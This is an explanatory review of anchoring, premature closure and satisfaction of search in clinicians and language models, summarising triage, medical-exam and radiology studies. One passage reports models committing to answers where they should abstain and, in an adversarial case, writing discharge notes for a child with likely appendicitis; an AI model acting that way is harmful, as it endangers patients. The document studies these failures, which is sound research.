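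After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of visits where it didn't. When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer if the note mentioned heart failure. They diagnosed a clot during 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% of those without, but within 30 days the rates of diagnosis were almost equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Clots were apparently about as common in both groups, but physicians found them later when the note mentioned heart failure. The note was accurate, since every patient had heart failure.

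As Ly and colleagues acknowledge, heart failure was not mentioned at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had more severe disease and fewer risk factors for clots. The 30-day figures are compatible with a true clot rate about a fifth lower in this group, but physicians tested these patients a third less often, so lower risk probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Patients who told the nurse about their heart failure may also have told the physician, who would then have anchored on the conversation rather than the note. And because the study measured whether physicians ordered a test, we can't tell from it whether they underweighted the evidence or stopped before gathering it, which is called premature closure.

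### Order effects in language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment for language models. In 60 of their questions, they first asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then asked for an estimate. They measured the pull of the anchor with an index:

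anchor index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| ÷ |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the median answer, and 1 means the median answers moved as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. In another 40 questions, they put an irrelevant number first and counted shifts of more than 20% as anchoring. Across both sets, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode to about 61% for a model with half a billion parameters. The reasoning models did best, though DeepSeek-R1, at 25%, was only slightly better than GPT-4o, at 27%. Reasoning reduced the effect more than the other remedies they tried,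 but none removed it.

Some of this behaviour may be sensible. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords has probably chosen a plausible number, so a model that doesn't know the answer can reasonably use it as a hint. Irrelevant numbers, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 in a question about a pelican's weight, had fairly little effect on the stronger models of 2025. The anchored share on such questions was 5% for Qwen3, 13% for GPT-4o and 15% for DeepSeek-R1.

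Tests with relevant evidence matter more for a reasoning procedure. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They tested for order effects by reordering the same results, and measured the effects in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Among the models they trained, the largest bias towards early evidence was 1.01 decibans. For comparison, a finding in the worked example loses 3.9 decibans when it moves from first place to second. Letting a model write out its reasoning reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

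In the same experiments, every model that Igoe and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its probabilities by more than new results justified. This suggests that models aren't simply slow to change their minds. A model can give too much weight to both the first result and later ones.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the weighting of early and late evidence directly. People and models played a game with four buttons. One button, which the player had to identify, showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player named a button. The researchers then fitted a memory parameter, β, to each player's choices. At zero, every observation counts equally. When β is negative, the weight of observation number u is

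weight = e^(β(u − 1))

With β = −0.69, for instance, the second observation counts half as much as the first, and the third counts a quarter as much. Guiomar and colleagues call players with a negative β "stubborn" and players with a positive β, who favour the latest evidence, "forgetful". Weak players were often stubborn or forgetful. Extended reasoning usually moved a model's β closer to zero. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh press and button A after that. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b switched to A at high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort.

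Models given free-form reasoning can still be sensitive to order, but these studies suggest that reasoning reduces the problem. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a standard statistical method on a different kind of task, estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements could change the language model's final state but not the statistical method's.

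### The triage study

The most direct claim in current research that models anchor concerns emergency triage, in which a nurse talks to each arriving patient and decides how urgent the case is. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to assign one of five urgency levels at five points in a conversation. The models first received only the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and then those turns plus a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the rest. The researchers used 425 conversations that language models had generated from hospital records and 50 that clinicians had written.

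Quadratic weighted kappa measured the models' agreement with the true level. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. On the generated conversations, they scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after four turns and between 0.33 and 0.46 at the end. No model improved significantly between the fourth turn and the end, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse.

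On 50 of the generated conversations, three clinicians and the six models could each decide when to commit to a level. The clinicians scored 0.929, 0.943 and 0.887. Among the models, Gemma-4-31B scored highest at 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215, and the two smallest scored barely above zero. The clinicians had between three months and two years of emergency experience, so the task did not require exceptional expertise. Their scores show that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level. However, the generated conversations may have been unusually hard for models, since all six did better on those written by clinicians, scoring between 0.48 and 0.63 at the end.

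Srirag and colleagues also tried to improve the result by changing how the models reasoned. The plain prompt asked for a triage level straight away, with native reasoning switched off. One alternative switched native reasoning on. Another used Plan-and-Solve prompting, which told the model to understand the presenting complaint, extract the clinical facts, decide which branch of the triage rules applies, and apply it, in that order. The table gives the scores for complete generated conversations and how much the plain-prompt score changed when the researchers altered the text.

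| Model | Plain prompt | Native reasoning | Plan-and-Solve | Complaint moved to end | Turns shuffled | Complaint deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.263 | −0.018 | −0.025 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.332 | 0.309 | 0.266 | −0.003 | −0.009 | −0.022 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.339 | 0.244 | 0.323 | −0.034 | −0.016 | −0.089 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.457 | 0.393 | 0.399 | +0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
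| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.347 | 0.316 | 0.309 | −0.026 | +0.018 | −0.062 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.391 | 0.321 | 0.268 | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.040 |

Neither native reasoning nor Plan-and-Solve helped any model on complete conversations, although a few models made small gains at earlier points. Comparing the two methods is more relevant to mandated procedures, because native reasoning is free-form while Plan-and-Solve prescribes an order that starts with the complaint. Plan-and-Solve scored lower than native reasoning for four models and higher for the two Gemma models, and the averages were almost identical, at 0.30 and 0.31. This is little evidence that the prescribed steps made fixation worse. The comparison is also limited because every prompt, including the plain one, contained the official triage rules as a fixed sequence and an instruction to follow them exactly, so no model worked without a mandated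 order.

One result is consistent with a procedure tying a model to the complaint. On the clinician-written conversations, Qwen-3.5-9B with Plan-and-Solve scored 0.731 after four turns but only 0.257 after the whole conversation, while with the plain prompt it stayed near 0.62. But this is one small model on 50 conversations, picked out from dozens of comparisons, and Claude, GPT-5.5 and the Gemma models had no comparable drop.

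### Whether the triage models really anchored

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, mainly because deleting the opening turns or shuffling the conversation lowered scores, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. But at the early checkpoints, shuffling changes which turns the model sees as well as their order. It tests the effect of order alone only at the end, when the model has the whole conversation either way.

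Moving the complaint to the end brought every model back to about its baseline, and shuffling all the turns did not significantly affect any of them. This suggests that the models relied on the complaint's content wherever it appeared, not just on its coming first. A stricter test would compare the labels case by case, because individual answers could change in both directions without changing the overall score.

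Some models may not even rely on the complaint. Deleting it did not significantly change the final scores of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B. The later turns probably repeat much of it, because the models could reconstruct it fairly well from those turns alone. The models also chose the second or third urgency level for most patients, and a model that gives nearly everyone a middle level will appear insensitive to new evidence regardless of what that evidence is.

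The study's design also rules out one form of anchoring, in which the model sticks to its own earlier answer. At each checkpoint, the model received the triage rules and the conversation so far, but not the level it had given before.

The researchers' other conclusion, that the models fail to integrate evidence, has better support. When asked to pick out warning signs from the later turns, Claude and GPT-5.5 found many of the same ones, and they found more in the most urgent cases. Yet in the four open-weight models, the probability of the correct level fell by a factor of about two to six as the generated conversations went on. The later turns clearly affected these models, but moved them away from the right answer. A model that only underweighted later evidence would still move toward the right answer, but not far enough. These models may instead have treated new evidence as support for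 a level they already favoured, or may have become more confident as the text got longer.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a similar failure. In a case of worsening asthma, the model identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A coverage list that included carbon dioxide would not have helped, because the model had already identified this decisive fact. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that underrated the urgency of an emergency. The model never underrated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

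### Correction before and after an answer

If committing to an answer anchors a model, a correction should help less after the model has answered than before. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *MissingBench-Verified*. From 175 photographs they made 452 edited images, each with one essential part of an object removed, such as the handlebar of a bicycle. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible, and on average the models correctly said no 50.6% of the time.

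The researchers then added a simulated object-detector report that correctly listed the part as not found. The average rose to 57.7% when the report came before the question and to 66.1% when it came after the model had answered. All nine models did better with the later report. Kimi K2.5 scored 45.1% with no report, 55.5% with the early one and 75.0% with the late one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2%, 55.3% and 61.5%.

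This is the opposite of what anchoring on a first answer predicts, but Luo and colleagues say they can't credit the difference to timing alone. The later request also quoted the model's first answer and asked it to reconsider, while the earlier one only supplied the report. The report was always true, so a model that gave in to any challenge would have scored well. Testing false reports, or a request to reconsider without a report, would show how much of the gain came from weighing the evidence.

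Depending on the model, 44% to 85% of first errors remained after the later report. Most errors also remained when the report came first, so the first answer may not be the cause. The average error rate fell from 49.4% to 42.3% with the early report and to 33.9% with the late one. The models may have relied more on their expectation that bicycles have handlebars than on anything they had written.

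### What a mandated step could add

Models can fixate on a complaint, a number or an expectation even when no developer has told them how to reason. To show that a mandated procedure adds to anchoring, a study therefore has to find that order matters more with the procedure than without it. In the worked example, suppose a model reasoning freely ends at 25% when the supporting finding comes first and at 16% when it comes second. If it ends at 38% and 9% under the procedure, the procedure has made the anchoring worse. If it ends at 25% and 16% again, the model still anchors, but the procedure isn't the cause.

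An early step that requires a "most likely" answer, like the second step in the shop example, seems the most likely to cause anchoring. It turns a tentative guess into a written commitment that the model can see at every later step. The order of required steps can change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they had to state the likelihood of the evidence before or after their other estimates. That experiment didn't ask for an early diagnosis, though, so it doesn't show that one causes anchoring.

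*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) proposes an experiment for physicians that would suit models too. It varies whether an early cue is neutral, such as a patient's place in the queue, or suggests a diagnosis, and whether participants must state a hypothesis before or after seeing the cue. This would help separate anchoring from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and discount the rest. For a model, researchers could place the step that requires a "most likely" answer either before or after the decisive evidence and change nothing else.

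For anchoring to make a model miss a later finding, the decisive evidence would have to arrive after the model commits to an answer. If the whole case is in the prompt, a reasoning model can settle on an answer before it writes the first required step, so its early answer already reflects the late evidence. The risk is greater for an agent that must name a suspected cause before it opens the files, or in a pipeline whose first call receives only part of the case. Developers of such systems could have the model list observations first and name a cause later. Ly and colleagues similarly suggest that hospital triage notes could give physicians the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis.

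## Premature closure: concluding before the evidence is in

Premature closure means reaching a conclusion before gathering enough evidence. A doctor or a model can do this even after correctly weighing every finding so far. It differs from anchoring, which is giving too much weight to early findings, and from satisfaction of search, which is failing to look for more findings after the first.

*Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010), a patient-safety bulletin from Pennsylvania, describes a patient who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and went home with a diagnosis of urinary tract infection. The next day, another hospital found a ruptured appendix. The bulletin lists the case as possible premature closure because the first physician omitted tests that would have revealed the problem.

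Suppose the physician had correctly put the chance of an infection at 90% and of appendicitis at 10%, and the patient turned out to have only appendicitis. The physician's only mistake was stopping at 90% when a scan could have shown which condition the patient had. If a scan had shown an inflamed appendix and the physician had explained it away, that would have been anchoring. If the patient had both conditions and the physician had stopped looking after confirming the infection, that would have been satisfaction of search.

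Whether it is too early to stop depends on what another check would gain:

expected benefit of a test = P(disease) × P(test finds it, if present) × harm avoided

Suppose a scan finds 90% of appendicitis cases, finding a case early avoids 100 units of harm, and the scan itself does 5 units of harm through expense, delay and false alarms. If a patient has a 10% chance of appendicitis, the scan's expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.90 × 100 = 9 units, so stopping without it is premature. At a 2% chance, the benefit falls to 1.8 units and stopping is reasonable. One in fifty of those patients will still have appendicitis, so a physician who misses a case hasn't necessarily stopped too soon.

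Published definitions are looser. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) defines premature closure as accepting a diagnosis "before it has been fully verified", which would make the reasonable decision at 2% an error too. The labels also overlap. In *The fallacy of a single diagnosis*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2023) found that people tended to overlook COVID-19 in a patient described as having its symptoms if the patient had another diagnosis, such as a positive flu test. A US government patient-safety site presents this as premature closure, but if the flu test is right, the error is closer to satisfaction of search. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* found a significant association between anchoring and premature closure in simulated emergencies, perhaps because someone who overrates the first explanation sees less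 need for another test.

### One hundred diagnostic errors

The best-known evidence that premature closure matters comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). They collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from quality-assurance work, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

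Graber and colleagues studied 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that cognitive factors contributed to 74 and system factors, such as poor communication and inefficient processes, to 65. *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* reports that both contributed to 46, which leaves 28 cases with only cognitive factors, 19 with only system factors and 7 with neither. The most common single cause was premature closure, which Graber and colleagues defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They rarely found that inadequate knowledge contributed. But they counted an average of about six contributing factors per case, so preventing premature closure alone might not have prevented many of the errors.

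The study had no comparison group of correct diagnoses. Suppose physicians do the same amount of checking in 1,000 visits, always stopping before they rule out the alternatives, and reach the right diagnosis in 990. They will have stopped early in all ten errors, but also in the 990 correct diagnoses.

### Judging a stop after the outcome

Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may also find faults they would otherwise miss. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and choose from a list the cognitive biases present in each. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They barely agreed on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044 for individual biases.

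The outcome of a case also affects how supervisors grade the diagnostic decisions in it. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked the decisions in six case descriptions. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which gave a good or bad outcome. Marks were out of ten, with 5 or below meaning insufficient performance. The average was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

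These experiments weaken the findings of Graber and colleagues, whose cases were all known errors. But hindsight alone may not have changed the ranking of causes. In the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians reported every individual bias 73 to 125% more often after a wrong diagnosis, so hindsight could have inflated the other causes about as much as premature closure. The lack of agreement is the greater problem for the ranking, because a different team might have labelled the same cases differently.

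In *Premature closure?*, Dhaliwal (2017) comments on that experiment from an expert diagnostician's point of view. A response, *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), credits Dhaliwal with refuting "the hypothesis of special cause", the idea that wrong conclusions must come from a different kind of thinking than right ones. The scan calculation supports this objection. If a physician skips the scan for fifty patients who each have a 2% risk, the same rule gives the right answer for about 49 of them and the wrong answer for about one.

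Despite this objection, premature closure can still be a real error. Skipping the scan at a 10% risk of appendicitis is a mistake even for the nine in ten patients who don't have it. A fair reviewer would have to judge the decision to stop by what the physician knew at the time, and look for the same mistake in cases that ended well.

### Stopping too soon or knowing too little

Missing knowledge can look like premature closure. A physician who doesn't know that appendicitis can resemble a urinary infection might put the chance of appendicitis at 0.1% instead of 10%. With that estimate, it is sensible to stop investigating, and a reminder to be thorough won't help much unless it mentions appendicitis.

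Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that knowledge matters more than Graber and colleagues found. They reviewed the medical literature and found that experiments could induce biases in clinicians, but it was unclear how much those biases contributed to real diagnostic errors. Teaching clinicians to recognise biases did not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits. The two groups may disagree partly because a medical record can show that a physician didn't order a test, but not the reason.

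An experiment with 62 hospital residents supports the emphasis on knowledge. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, the residents first saw cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed four similar cases with other causes. Those who knew more about the features that distinguish the diseases gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. However, the experiment measured availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, rather than premature closure, and the researchers could not assign knowledge at random.

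*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a randomised experiment, observed closure more directly. Students spent less time on a case when they received misleading information early, but not when they received it later. The researchers treat premature closure as a consequence of the misleading information and the confidence it creates. They also suggest that people who know less are more susceptible. If models respond the same way, a procedure that begins with a suggestive summary could shorten the search that follows.

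Experience doesn't always protect against premature closure. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, gave four difficult cases to 25 medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty physicians. The first four rounds of information pointed to a narrowing range of diagnoses, and later rounds conflicted with that range. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the faculty surely knew more medicine. The more accurate participants considered more diagnoses, requested more rounds of information and were more willing to change their minds. These are only correlations, and someone who knew the relevant disease may have kept requesting information for that reason.

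The dispute matters for mandatory procedures because a required step can make a reasoner keep going but can't supply missing knowledge unless the step contains it.

### Language models that answer when they should not

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models released before May 2026. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. The models still answered 55–81% of the unanswerable questions from MedQA and 53–82% of those from AfriMed-QA.

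The researchers also used open-ended questions. Two of the five tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the answers using criteria written by physicians. The main results use GPT-5.4's grades, including those it gave its own answers. On average, the models answered inappropriately in 30% of 861 health conversations and 78% of 191 adversarial requests, which physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The rate was 73% to 96% on vague questions with no obvious danger, but 5% to 36% on vague questions that suggested an emergency, so the models seemed to respond more readily to signs of danger than to missing information.

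A safety prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For the exam questions, it told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows the rates of inappropriate answers with and without the prompt.

| Model | Unanswerable MedQA questions | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
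| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Grok 3 improved the most on the exam questions but became less accurate on those that had a correct answer. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

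Handler and colleagues define premature closure as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which is broader than the clinical definition. It covers any case in which a model answers when it should have asked a question, abstained, referred the patient to urgent care or refused. The exam questions gave models no way to gather more evidence. A model could have worked out the right answer, seen that it was not among the options and picked the nearest one because the question seemed to require a choice.

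Some of the adversarial failures weren't diagnostic errors either. One request described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. Some responses correctly named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but dangerously complied and wrote the notes anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 also had the worst rate of the five models on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests, which makes it doubtful that the tests measure a single tendency.

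The vague questions come closest to the clinical meaning, since the model could have asked for the missing facts. Even for these questions, a direct answer isn't always premature closure. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending follow-up. Handler and colleagues use this response to illustrate premature closure, but Grok hadn't settled on a cause, and the standard prompt had asked for a "clear, direct" response.

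In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two faults that premature closure can involve. A model may be too confident in a wrong diagnosis, or it may fail to recognise that asking or abstaining would be better. The second fault can occur without the first, for example when a model answers despite low confidence because its training favours responding. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring confidence and the decision to answer separately, using pairs of questions in which one gives enough information and the other doesn't.

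The required format could have contributed to the exam results. Handler and colleagues had the models give their choice first, then a code for abstaining, a confidence score and a rationale. A model that hadn't already reasoned privately would have committed to an option before writing any justification. The study had no condition that put the rationale first, so we can't tell whether the order mattered.

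### Models that choose when to stop

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, measured more directly when models stop seeking information. They tested 32 models on 20 invented blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to planning long-term treatment. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information, such as a blood count or a scan, or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

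The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Several models requested only one or two items in the last round, so they never saw the genetic results that treatment depended on. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

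Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation was a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. But more capable models may be better at both choosing tests and interpreting them. The study didn't include a condition in which the models received the complete file, which would have shown how many errors came from stopping early. About 41% of requests also failed to produce the item, often because they were invalid or asked for something not yet available, so some models may have stopped because earlier requests had failed.

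The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 look for errors in 1,008 reasoning records from 17 models. It found errors in only 8.8% of them, most commonly satisfaction of search, premature closure and anchoring. It judged each error by the information the model had at the time, which reduces hindsight bias, and it did not count incomplete workups, which the study measured separately. A model can therefore stop too early and still write reasoning that looks sound. Of the records, 91% met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning.

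### What a mandate does to the stopping point

A mandatory procedure can delay a model's conclusion by requiring checks it would otherwise have skipped. A compulsory scan, for instance, would probably have revealed the appendicitis. But a procedure can also lead a model to a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, because the model reaches the final step whether or not it has found enough evidence. In the shop example, a model that has quoted one line of code can treat "gather evidence" as complete and move on to the next step, which is to propose a fix.

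The effect of a mandatory procedure on premature closure depends largely on whether it sets a minimum number of checks or a fixed number. Suppose half of a developer's files are easy and need two checks, and half are hard and need six. Without a procedure, a model does two checks on every easy file. It does all six on 60% of the hard files and stops after two on the rest. It therefore checks 80% of all files sufficiently, with an average of 3.2 checks per file. Requiring at least six checks would raise this to 100%, but the model would do unnecessary work on the easy files. Requiring exactly four would lower it to 50%, even though the average number of checks would rise to four.

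The evidence only partly addresses the first effect, that required checks delay closure. Handler and colleagues showed that a confidence rule for when to answer can make models commit less often, but they did not test a required check. Braitsch and colleagues showed that models allowed to decide when to stop often leave much of the evidence unread, so required checks could help. Some diagnostic pipelines now include an explicit check for premature closure.

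None of these studies tests the second effect, because none compares a conclusion on a fixed schedule with one that the model can postpone. In the cancer cases, which come closest, every model had to give a diagnosis in each round, so it had already given two before the third. Requests dropped in the third round, as they would if the earlier diagnoses had made the case seem settled, but Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the growing length of the conversation caused the drop. Removing the first two diagnoses from some runs would help separate these explanations.

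Developers can let the final step return "not enough evidence" instead of a conclusion, but models may still answer when they should abstain. In tests by Handler and colleagues, models answered about 70% of the unanswerable exam questions even though the standard prompt allowed them to abstain. Telling them when to abstain reduced this to 48%.

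## Satisfaction of search: missing the second finding after the first

A reviewer can reach a correct conclusion on good evidence and still leave something out. In the shop example, a model that reports the date bug but not the open database connection shows satisfaction of search only if finding the bug made it miss the connection. If it would also have missed the connection in a file without the date bug, it is bad at spotting open connections.

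Radiologists described satisfaction of search in the 1960s. The name reflects their hypothesis that a reader who had found one abnormality felt satisfied and stopped looking. Psychologists who later reproduced the effect with letters on a screen call it a "subsequent search miss", a term that does not assume a cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed the work in both fields in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* and concluded that such misses can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

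### Reading the same radiograph with and without a nodule

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) tested for the effect using two versions of the same image. One showed only the patient's real, or "native", abnormality. The other also had a simulated nodule, a small round spot, somewhere else in the image. The researchers scored only what readers reported about the native abnormality. Because that abnormality was identical in both versions, any drop in its detection had to come from the nodule. Comparing patients who have two abnormalities with patients who have one would not isolate the effect, because the first group's images may be harder to read for other reasons.

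The same design would work for code. A researcher could give a model the invoice file with and without the date bug, and record only whether it reported the open connection.

Researchers record false reports as well as correct ones, because a reader who calls everything abnormal will miss nothing. They also ask readers to rate their confidence. From these ratings they draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of real abnormalities a reader reports against the share of normal cases the reader wrongly reports as abnormal, as the threshold for reporting moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve measures how well the reader separates abnormal from normal cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

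In the 1990 experiment, adding nodules significantly reduced the average area under the individual readers' curves (p = 0.025) and a second measure of accuracy (p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers' results into one curve, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.047. The experiment established the effect in the laboratory but could not explain what caused it.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

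Readers may miss a second finding because they stop searching once they have found the first. They may instead keep searching but fail to recognise the second because the first takes up attention or memory. Or they may see the second finding but become less willing to report it. These explanations predict different patterns and suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | Search after the first find | False reports | Remedy it suggests |
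|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Shorter | Fewer | Make the reader continue |
| Attention or memory | Not necessarily shorter | No clear change | Remove the first finding from view and search again |
| Reluctance to report | Not necessarily shorter | Fewer | Ask for doubtful findings too |

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) tested the first explanation by timing ten observers. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, observers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25 seconds, and made false reports at 33 seconds. Their total time was the same whether an image had two abnormalities, one or none. This seems to rule out early stopping, but the total includes time spent examining the nodule. An observer who spends ten of the 46 seconds on a nodule has only 36 left for the rest of the image.

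Later experiments on chest CT, with 18 and 14 readers, make this concern more serious. A CT scan consists of many slices, so researchers can measure how long a reader spends on each part. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Satisfaction of search* that when a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent on average 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the others. Total time did not differ significantly. Most of the readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.

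Hollingworth and colleagues then measured search time directly. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 volunteers to click on every face they could find. Each scene came in three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Volunteers found the hard face in 58.3% of scenes where it was alone and 48.1% of scenes that also had an easy face. When they missed the hard face, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up if it was the only face, and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one, excluding the time spent reporting it. Volunteers who searched longer after a first find tended to have a smaller drop in finding the hard face when an easy one was present, with a correlation of −0.32.

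Eighteen radiologists doing the same task showed a larger drop, from 68.5% to 50.0%, and they also stopped sooner after a first find. The sample was small and the images showed forests, so the experiment doesn't establish what happens in a hospital, but it does show that stopping early can be a substantial cause of missed second findings.

A statistical trap makes such results easy to exaggerate. Researchers often count only the trials in which people found the easy target first. This leaves out trials in which the hard target happened to be conspicuous and people found it first, so detection of the hard target looks worse than it was. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that this selection can produce an effect where none exists. When they corrected for it, two of their own data sets no longer showed a significant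 effect. Hollingworth and colleagues applied a version of the correction, which gives the detection rate to expect if the first find did no harm:

expected rate = (P × F) ÷ (P × F + 1 − P)

Here P is the detection rate for the hard target when it appears alone, and F is the share of trials with both targets found in which people found the easy one first. In the forest experiment, P was 0.583 and F was about 0.88, so the expected rate was roughly 55%. The observed rate was 46%, so selection explained only part of the loss. Anyone who scores a model only on files where it reported the obvious bug first would need a similar correction.

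Expectations also affect when people stop searching. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of the task in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* and varied how often scenes contained two faces. They predicted that people who rarely saw two would stop earlier and miss more second faces, and the size of the effect changed in the predicted direction. A procedure that asks for "the most likely fault" may create a similar expectation of only one fault.

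### Looking at an abnormality without recognising it

Early stopping can't explain every miss, because readers often look directly at the abnormality they fail to report. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*. They spent 7.80 seconds looking at native abnormalities they missed when a nodule was present, and 7.45 seconds when it was absent. The nodule made the radiologists miss more abnormalities without reducing the time they spent looking at them.

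Adamo and colleagues describe experiments that suggest memory is partly responsible for these misses. People missed fewer second targets when the first target disappeared from the screen once found. In another experiment, the search ended as soon as people found the first target, and the same display returned a few trials later without it. They then found the remaining target as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start. Keeping track of the first target seems to use some of the capacity people need to recognise the next one.

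The first find may also prime people to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second items when the two items were the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed fewest when the items were identical, though the effect didn't disappear. If so, a reviewer who has just found a wrong comparison may be better prepared to notice another one than to notice an unclosed connection.

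More serious first findings did not cause more misses in experiments on simulated trauma patients, even though they give the reader a better reason to feel that the job is done. In *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (2007) assembled images of three body areas for each of 70 patients. The first area either did or didn't show a fracture, and the researchers scored the detection of subtle fractures in the other two. Minor first fractures substantially reduced detection among 12 readers. Severe fractures of the neck or pelvis had no such effect on another 12 readers, or on 17 orthopaedic readers.

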